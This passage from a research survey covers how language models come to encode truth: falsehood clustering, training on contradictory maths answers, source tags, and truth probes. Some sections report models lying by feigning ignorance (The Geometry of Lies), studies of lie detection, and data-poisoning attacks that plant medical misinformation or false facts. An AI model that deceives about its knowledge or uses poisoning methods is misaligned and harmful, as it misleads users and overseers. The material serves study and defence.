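In the simplified model with fixed attention, the encoding appeared even at $\rho=1$, where every training statement was true. The first statement always affects this model's predictions, so "The capital of France" pushes it towards "Paris" even when it should be predicting Churchill's nationality. During training, it learns to use the word "Paris" to cancel that push. When the model was later given a false statement, the cancellation failed and exposed the mismatch. A model can therefore learn the comparison from true statements alone, but training on them doesn't reward it for doing so, and a less constrained model learns an easier solution.

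At $\rho=1$, a model that has memorized the facts would still give "Tokyo" a very low probability after "the capital of France", and a researcher could use that probability to classify the statement. The model fails only in that it keeps no lasting record that something was wrong after it processes "Tokyo".

In these experiments, one false sequence in a thousand helps, whereas a single unlabelled falsehood could make a learner in Gold's game fail. The results differ because the false statements here come in pairs and because their errors are random, which leaves the correct attribute for each subject by far the most common.

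### Factual sentences and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on text closer to English than four-token sequences. They used short factual sentences from CounterFact, a dataset that covers facts such as where people were born and which languages they speak. They made false versions by replacing the correct attribute with another of the same kind, then joined two true sentences or two false ones. They trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers of up to nine layers on this text, with $\rho=0.99$.

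These models also memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer distinguished the two almost perfectly, and the models were less confident in the memorized answer after a false sentence. But the researchers trained each model on a single kind of fact and left open whether the encoding carries over to other kinds. It would have to carry over for a developer to use it to recognize falsehoods on new subjects.

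They also tested Meta's Llama-3-8B, which was pretrained on real text. They gave it true sentences about the languages people speak, each preceded by two other sentences of the same kind. The model gave the correct final word a probability about 4.5 times lower when the preceding sentences were false than when they were true. They then added a steering vector to the activations in one layer. The vector pointed from the average false statement to the average true one, and adding it tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

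The steering result suggests that Llama uses the truth signal to make predictions, but neither result shows that the signal arose because falsehoods cluster in Llama's training text. A model could also become less confident because it continues the pattern in the preceding examples, which pair names with the wrong languages. All the sentences in a prompt concerned the same kind of fact, which may also have affected the results. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that relevant context usually changes a model's representation of truth more than random context does.

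Checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B, an open model pretrained on web text, give a rough view of how such a signal develops. The researchers gave each checkpoint groups of four factual statements and measured how often it completed the last one correctly and how much less certain it was, by entropy, when the earlier statements were false. They also measured how well a probe could tell whether the context was true, where a score of 0.5 is chance level.

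| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Memorization rises fastest early, while sensitivity to false context keeps growing longer. But the three measures rise together for much of training, without the long gap between phases seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing in a large model's training data.

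They also found no sign that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia. The signal builds up gradually over many layers, so large models probably compute truth differently from the one-layer model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that early layers mostly represent whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and that truth becomes readable in later layers.

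### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The argument holds only if two things are true of ordinary text. The first is that the most common answer to a question is usually right. The four-token corpus guarantees this because its errors are random. Even at $\rho=0.5$, a subject's correct attribute is about 500 times as common as any particular wrong one, so "true" in this experiment just means "most common".

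Suppose unreliable writers all repeated the same myths, giving the same wrong attribute for each subject. Tracking the hidden bit would still save $H_2(\rho)$, so a model would have the same reason to separate the two kinds of text. But if most of the text were unreliable, the model would store the myths as facts and treat the truths as mismatches.

The other requirement is that falsehoods cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a dataset that labels whether events mentioned in articles happened. They kept 71,274 events with definite labels from 2,913 articles, and 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false". Both events were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance.

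These labels record whether an event happened, not whether a statement is true. The sentence "The ship did not sink" can be accurate even though the sinking is labeled a false event. The figures therefore show that articles differ in how often they mention things that didn't happen. They are not evidence that articles with one false statement tend to contain others.

The clustering would be weak even if the labels did measure false statements. If one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1% to 4.3%. Knowing only whether one earlier event was false would reduce a model's uncertainty about the next by about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched, as they do in the four-token corpus. A long document would supply more evidence, so the actual reduction could be larger. Measuring it would require documents in which every statement had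 been fact-checked.

It is still plausible that errors cluster, since conspiracy sites contain more of them than encyclopedias do. But the two also differ in style and subject, and a model could lower its loss by tracking those differences instead of truth.

### Later tests of the two accounts

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested parts of these accounts in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. If a model's truth signal simply followed whichever writer or character it was imitating, role-play should change it. The researchers fine-tuned the model to play historical figures such as Darwin, then used probes to score false claims that the character would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the claims' scores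 rose by only 0.05.

The signal can change, though. Training on narrowly harmful examples, which can make a model misbehave much more widely, raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Role-play also had some effect. Falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected. These results suggest that a model can imitate a speaker without adopting the speaker's view of what is true, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text.

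*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) separated style from knowledge more directly. It examined models saying "I do not know the answer", sometimes honestly and sometimes when they did know. The wording is identical in both cases, so style can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies. The study derived "persona directions" from the difference in activations between deceptive and honest role-play. The main persona directions distinguished these replies no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen and barely better in Gemma, though one worked in Mistral.

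They also built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial after every question. The direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. This result concerns whether a model can answer a question, not whether a statement is true. But it fits the view that models have some information about their own knowledge that doesn't depend on how a speaker sounds.

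Evidence is mixed on whether models judge a statement by comparing it with a stored fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, testing each in six formats, including open questions and true-or-false judgements. The ability to judge statements emerged late, as the two-phase account predicts. Yet in 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model knew a fact in one format and was competent in another format, but did not show the fact in the second format when expected.

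They also searched several models for the parts that support each fact in each format. In one typical test, switching off the parts for one format cut performance in that format by 29–89%, while performance in the others changed by at most 8%. If a model used the same stored fact to judge "Paris is the capital of France" and to answer "What is the capital of France?", damaging one ability should also damage the other. However, the search deliberately favoured parts that affected only one format, so it shows that separate parts exist but doesn't rule out shared ones. True-or-false judgements were also the hardest to isolate, as would be expected if they relied partly on shared facts.

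The order of the two phases may also be less stable in large models. Wen and colleagues found jumps between "true" and "sounds true", so a model's ability to tell them apart can vanish after it has appeared. In their tests, a single training step didn't cause such jumps, and averaging five checkpoints reduced but didn't eliminate them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned earlier, and that the latest training data affect which the model uses.

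A rival explanation, which doesn't require clustering, is that a model may favour the truth because it is easier to compress. Correct answers follow rules that a model can learn, unlike random errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a modest preference for correct answers in models trained on both correct and incorrect mathematics, but it disappeared when the errors followed a coherent rule.

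## Training experiments on contradictory answers and unreliable sources

Suppose half of the training text about a problem gives the answer $2x+15$ and the other half gives $2x+11$. A model that only learned frequencies would assign both answers the same probability. Krestnikov tested whether training still favours the correct answer, and whether this depends on the kind of mistake in the incorrect text.

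The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one, in the same format, with nothing to show which was correct. In one version of the corpus, the incorrect solution contained a random slip, such as $6x+15-4x=2x+11$. In another, all the incorrect solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$. The random slips are like typing mistakes, while the errors that follow a rule, which Krestnikov calls coherent, are more like a popular myth.

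Krestnikov trained small transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million weights from scratch on this text. Later experiments used other mathematical text and models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights.

### Why comparing two answers can mislead

Researchers usually test for a preference for the truth by checking whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one incorrect answer. This test overstates that preference when there are many possible wrong answers. The two models below only reproduce the frequencies in their training data and have no preference for the truth.

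| Possible errors | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each error | Pairwise test | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Tie | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | Correct answer always wins | 50% |

With ten possible errors, the correct answer wins every comparison only because the errors split their half of the probability. Krestnikov avoided this problem by comparing the correct answer with all the errors together. If $c$ is the probability of the correct answer and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the probabilities of the possible errors, the correct answer's share is

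$$\frac{c}{c+e_1+\dots+e_n}.$$

To calculate the share, a program listed every incorrect solution the error generator could have written, an average of 12 per problem. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many incorrect solutions were possible.

### Random slips and false rules

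The table gives the results for the main corpus.

| Weights | Pairwise test, random slips | Share, random slips | Share, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors by only 9 points over the baseline, whereas the pairwise test suggests 37 points. A second corpus, from a different generator, gave almost the same share at that model size (59.4%) and a similar preference in models with 12 million or more weights.

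Small models spread some probability over solutions that never appeared in training, and the share counts all of it against the correct answer, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on related problems with no incorrect solutions, where the share should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

Training gave the models no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

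Wikipedia text gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in only 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

A learner with a simplicity prior would be in the same position, since $a(b+c)=ab+c$ takes no longer to write down than the correct rule.

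### Errors that a model can predict

Random slips and false rules differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran a more controlled experiment on the larger models. Each arithmetic problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the share always counted all of them. Only the method of picking the wrong answer for the training text changed. For example, one method used the last digit of a number in the problem to choose which of ten fixed amounts to add to the product. A model can learn this pattern, just as it can learn a false rule.

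| How the text picks the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that no model managed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

When the text followed one false rule throughout, the share was between 49.3% and 50.7%. The calculation the model did not learn is as fixed as the one-digit method, but its errors are effectively random for the model, and the correct answer kept its advantage. That advantage apparently depends on whether the model can predict the error, not on whether a rule produced it.

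A share below 50% doesn't show that a model favours the false system. In the one-digit condition, a model with 474 million weights gave the correct answer about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit picked. Across all answers, much of the probability not given to the correct one went to other wrong answers, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov had deleted the models' weights and couldn't check this. The conditions also used different problems. The preference for correct answers over random errors may depend on the model's design too, since an older type of transformer with 413 million weights scored only 51.2%.

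### The withdrawn explanation

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Two experiments seemed to confirm that this preference is stronger when the competing false system is more complicated.

One experiment chose at random among several false rules for each problem. With one, two, and ten rules, the pairwise score was 47%, 79%, and 90%, while the correct answer's share was 47.9%, 47.8%, and 38.7%. The apparent preference for correct answers came entirely from splitting the errors' probability among different wrong answers.

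The other experiment, a "ladder", used a single false rule that added an amount from a table to the first product in each solution. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and a larger table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew, the correct answer's share in the model with 86 million weights rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov counted only the one wrong answer in the text. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when the count included every wrong answer the table allowed.

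In the current version, Krestnikov treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not a demonstrated mechanism. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that coherent errors fall below chance and that the preference for truth exists in models of every size.

The finding about false rules has an exception when the table has a single entry. The rule then always adds the same amount, which is as coherent as a false rule can be, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov's only explanation is that this rule changes the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct. Models therefore favor the correct answer over some coherent errors, but nobody has established which ones.

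Another result suggests that contradictions with other text may matter. When Krestnikov added steps that checked one kind of problem against another, models preferred the correct solution to the coherent error in 60–71% of pairs. The size of this preference is uncertain because the experiment used only the pairwise test.

### Frequency and written answers

Real text rarely contains exactly as many false statements as true ones. When Krestnikov varied the proportions for the smallest model, it preferred coherent errors as soon as they were in the majority. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

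The correct answer does better against random errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model with 86 million weights assigned the correct answer 36% of the probability, although frequency alone would give it 20%. Errors together received most of the probability, but the correct answer beat an individual error in about three-quarters of comparisons.

Splitting probability among different wrong answers therefore makes a model look better in a test, but it can also help the model answer questions. If the correct answer has 36% of the probability and no error has more than 20%, a model that always writes its most likely answer will be right. Krestnikov had models write answers to 500 problems and checked them with an algebra program. Models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of the problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with false rules. The gap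 was widest in factoring, at 70% against 38%, and no model solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

### Tags that mark a reliable source

A coherent myth may look as plausible as the truth, but a model might still reject it if its sources are often wrong. Joshi and colleagues' models learned to predict which speakers would give true answers. A model might also learn to absorb new claims more readily from some sources than from others.

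In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. For example, if "xyz" replaced "Cleopatra", the answer to "What did xyz do?" might be "Queen". Separate training documents defined the aliases, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. One tag always came with definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions, and another always came with definitions that contradicted them.

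The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, half with each tag, and gave it no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the information from the reliable source more when answering questions.

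No definition was labeled false, so the model could learn that a source was unreliable only from conflicts between its definitions and other training text. A tag can also mislead the model when a usually reliable source is wrong or a usually unreliable one is right. In another experiment, 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the tags made no difference.

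Pretraining on real text isn't necessary for this effect, since a small model trained from scratch on definitions of numbers showed a weak version of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation. They couldn't identify which tag an alias had come with by probing the model's activations, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. Contrary to the simple account, when they asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

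### Domain names and junk data

A web page's address already serves as a source tag. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how such tags affect what a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. One-eighth of the text covered a limited set of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared.

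Adding junk text to the training data reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 compared with training on the useful text alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times, the token eliminated the reduction. Because they never told the models what the token meant, they conclude that a model can learn on its own which websites are rich in knowledge.

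But the junk was no less true than the useful text. The models learned to favour sources whose facts recurred, which would include a website that keeps repeating the same conspiracy theory. When the junk was about only 1,000 people, so its facts recurred constantly, it did not impair the models' learning of the useful facts, even without a token. The experiment therefore shows that models can identify sources worth memorizing, not that they can identify accurate ones.

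Developers have since tried adding source information to real text in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, because models that have only seen text with domain names do worse when the names are missing. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of a model trained normally on 100 billion.

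The same study found no noticeable benefit from labels for educational quality or topic. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can speed up training if they are fine-grained enough, but that using them with web addresses brought no gain over web addresses alone. These experiments measured how quickly models learn, not whether they reject false claims.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that source tags can also make models worse at inferring hidden properties of a document from a short passage. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, models learned to separate true from false text because they had to infer from a sequence's first statement whether the sequence was reliable. A tag that showed whether it was reliable would remove this reason to learn the distinction.

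### When a source tag can replace a truth label

A tag is useful only if the learner can find out which sources are reliable. Sometimes it can do so from how often the sources agree. Suppose three websites answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If two of them are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

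$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

Suppose websites A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Only two explanations fit these figures. Either A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Assuming that most websites are right more often than wrong rules out the second explanation, so a learner can work out each site's accuracy without any labelled statements.

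This wouldn't work with only two websites, because many pairs of accuracies would produce the same rate of agreement. It would also fail if the sites copied one another. If B and C repeat the same myths, they will agree more often than independent sites would, and the learner will overestimate their accuracy. A few labelled statements could correct this by showing how often each site is wrong.

Even with a perfect estimate of a site's accuracy, a learner would know that a claim on site A is 90% likely to be true, but not which claims make up the false 10%. A tag can still stand in for a truth label when sources differ greatly in accuracy, each source is about equally accurate on old and new subjects, and independent text exists to check them against, but it helps least with the rare mistakes of good sources.

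A model may also fail to apply what it has learned about which sources are reliable. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory answers from reliable and unreliable sources in the same prompt, and no model consistently favored the reliable source. Llama models tended to favor whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favored the last. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

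### Misconceptions and medical misinformation

Common misconceptions are coherent and often widespread, the two features that made errors hardest to filter out in Krestnikov's experiments. Krestnikov compares the false rules to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The frequency results fit the early trend on that test, where larger models did worse. Even larger models later reversed the trend, but they may have benefited from web pages that label popular myths as false, or from post-training. The reversal therefore doesn't show that a model can overcome a myth using unlabelled text alone.

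A falsehood can affect a model even if it is rare in the corpus as a whole. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. Misinformation that makes up one token in 100,000 overall could still be a large part of everything the corpus contains about a particular vaccine.

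Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The filter relies on statements that people have marked as true, and unlabelled training text doesn't provide those labels.

### A false story without its false number

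Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied real posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, less than 2% of the total.

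After training on the original posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers to requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. It did so in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

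Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but described the charges accurately never led to such claims. This makes it harder to choose negative examples for training, because labeling "183 people were arrested for arson" as false doesn't show whether the mistake is the number, the arrests or both.

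### How falsehoods affect later correction

Correcting a false answer may not correct everything that depends on it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They tested each model directly and in a game. In the game, a fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital and used the answers to pick one of eight cities.

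After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, but the program picked it in only 3–21% of games. With Gemma 2 9B, the program picked the correct city in 62% of games, compared with 88% after training on true statements. Picks of the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop, because answers that mixed truth with falsehood could point to an unrelated city.

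The researchers then tried to correct a Qwen model by training it on the true capitals. Afterward, it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than random guessing would. A model that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same extra training. When the original training text had contained both the true and the false statements, the corrected model won 82.7% of games.

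These results come from a few runs of one model, and some other models lost the ability to play even without training on false statements. The correction consisted only of true statements and never labelled the earlier ones as false, so we don't yet know whether negative examples would have repaired the model better.

Some bad data in pretraining may make later correction easier. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of about a billion weights on filtered web text, with or without posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. They then tried to make the models less toxic, using methods that included steering the activations away from toxicity and preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test, where lower is better.

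| Pretraining text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic before correction but much less toxic after it. Probes also identified toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained on such posts. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity together with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to change one without the others. However, steering worked less well when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text, and strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text.

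Falsehood may not work the same way as toxicity. An insult is often recognizable from its wording, while "Sydney is the capital of Australia" looks like any other sentence about a capital, so a model needs to know the truth before it can group such sentences together. But the toxicity finding is consistent with Ravfogel and colleagues' result that a truth encoding never appeared when all the training sequences were true. If the finding also applies to falsehood, removing every falsehood from pretraining text could make honesty training harder. Developers who left falsehoods in would still need to label the kind of text to avoid, as Li and colleagues did for toxicity, but they might need fewer labels.

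## Probes trained on labelled true and false statements

Like the probes that detected toxic text in the 4chan experiment, a truth probe reads a model's activations. It estimates whether the statement the model is processing is true. If a truth probe works on a base model, the activations contain some information related to truth after pretraining alone, regardless of what the model goes on to write.

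### How to build a truth probe

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. Activations at earlier words can't reflect the words that follow.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights define a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that such a direction may arise because falsehoods cluster in training text.

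One common way to choose the weights is logistic regression, which looks for the weights that make the labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose a simpler method. They take the average activation for true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtract the average for false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and four statements give the values below.

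| Statement | Label | Activation | Score from the means | Score from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Otters eat fish. | True | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Otters eat bark. | False | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so $\theta$ is (2, 0). With a threshold of zero, this probe wrongly classifies "Paris is in Japan" as true and "Otters eat fish" as false, because the topic also affects the first number. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. This cancels the effect of the topic, so all four statements are classified correctly.

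But the better classifier isn't always the better guide to how the model represents truth. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for "Paris is in Japan" gives (3, 2), the activation for "Paris is in France". Adding (1, −1), which is enough to raise the logistic regression score from −1 to 1, gives (2, 1), which is neither statement's activation. To classify more statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark adjust $\theta$ for how activations vary within each class. Here, that would turn $\theta$ towards (1, −1).

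Both methods need labelled false statements. Without the "Japan" and "bark" rows, there would be no second average to subtract. So a probe learns from negative examples even if the model it is applied to never had any. Its success shows that someone with labels can extract the information from the model. It doesn't show that a learner could do without negative examples, or that the model itself uses the information as truth.

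Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy bears only on the first condition. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

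### Testing on new topics

A probe trained and tested on statements about cities may succeed by learning which city names go with which countries. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) therefore trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. Its 6,084 statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, false statements were made by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

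Their probe was a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. For Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on statements about chemical elements to 92% on statements about cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when given internal representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements probably wasn't enough to tell true from false. OPT also scored 54% when asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

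Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT write its own sentences, and three people checked 245 of them. The probe's accuracy was at most 64%, because it classified too many sentences as true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, the best accuracy on the rest was 71%. What the probe had learned about truth therefore carried over to the model's own sentences, but it needed a new threshold.

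A few examples suggest that the probe wasn't just measuring how likely the text was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. Unusual wording still affected the probe, which gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 but only 0.05 when the last words were "a basketeer".

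### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe for a Llama model with 33 billion weights and got similar accuracy on new topics, including 81–83% on scientific facts. When they tested it on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. On negated statements about companies, it was 43–56%.

The probe's accuracy was 37%, so reversing every answer would give 63%. It had evidently found a property that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but often with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is how closely the terms are associated, since "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

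Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. The general direction $t_G$ separates true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. The other direction, $t_P$, also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements. Leaving out the effect of topic, the activation is

$$a=\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

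where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. For example, let $t_G$ be (1, 0) and $t_P$ be (0, 2).

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score after training on affirmative statements | Score after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
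| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2) and misclassifies every negated statement. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves (1, 0), which correctly classifies true and false statements of both kinds.

The angle between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements depends on the relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$. If $t_P$ is $s$ times as long as $t_G$ and at right angles to it, the two directions are $(1,s)$ and $(1,-s)$, and their dot product is $1-s^2$. They point in broadly opposite directions when $s$ is large, are at right angles when $s=1$, and align as $s$ approaches zero. Marks and Tegmark saw this progression across the layers of Llama 2 13B, which would fit with $t_P$ shrinking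 relative to $t_G$ in later layers.

The two-direction account may also explain why adding 550 negated company statements to Levinstein and Herrmann's training set raised their probes' accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%. The training set already had about 16,000 mostly affirmative statements, so the added statements made up roughly 3% of the total, too few to cancel $t_P$.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-direction pattern in several Llama and Gemma models, including a base model. They trained a probe on simple statements of both kinds, and it classified such statements with 94% accuracy. It also reached 95% on 52 more realistic scenarios in which Llama 3 8B sometimes lied, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a combination of other features that may not always occur together in new kinds of text, and the reply was that tests so far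 can't rule this out. Balancing the dataset for negation keeps the probe from using negation as a substitute for truth, but there could be other such features that nobody has thought to balance.

### Truth and likely text

Negated statements also help separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. For Spanish–English translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that only measured likelihood would therefore do well on the ordinary statements and badly on the negated ones.

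Researchers trained a probe to track how likely text is rather than whether it is true. Its training text made no factual claims and ended with either a model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. As expected, the probe was accurate on ordinary translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. Truth probes generalized better than this one, so they had learned something besides likelihood.

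Some probes transferred well between datasets that share no subject and little wording. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for the "larger" and "smaller" comparisons in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model.

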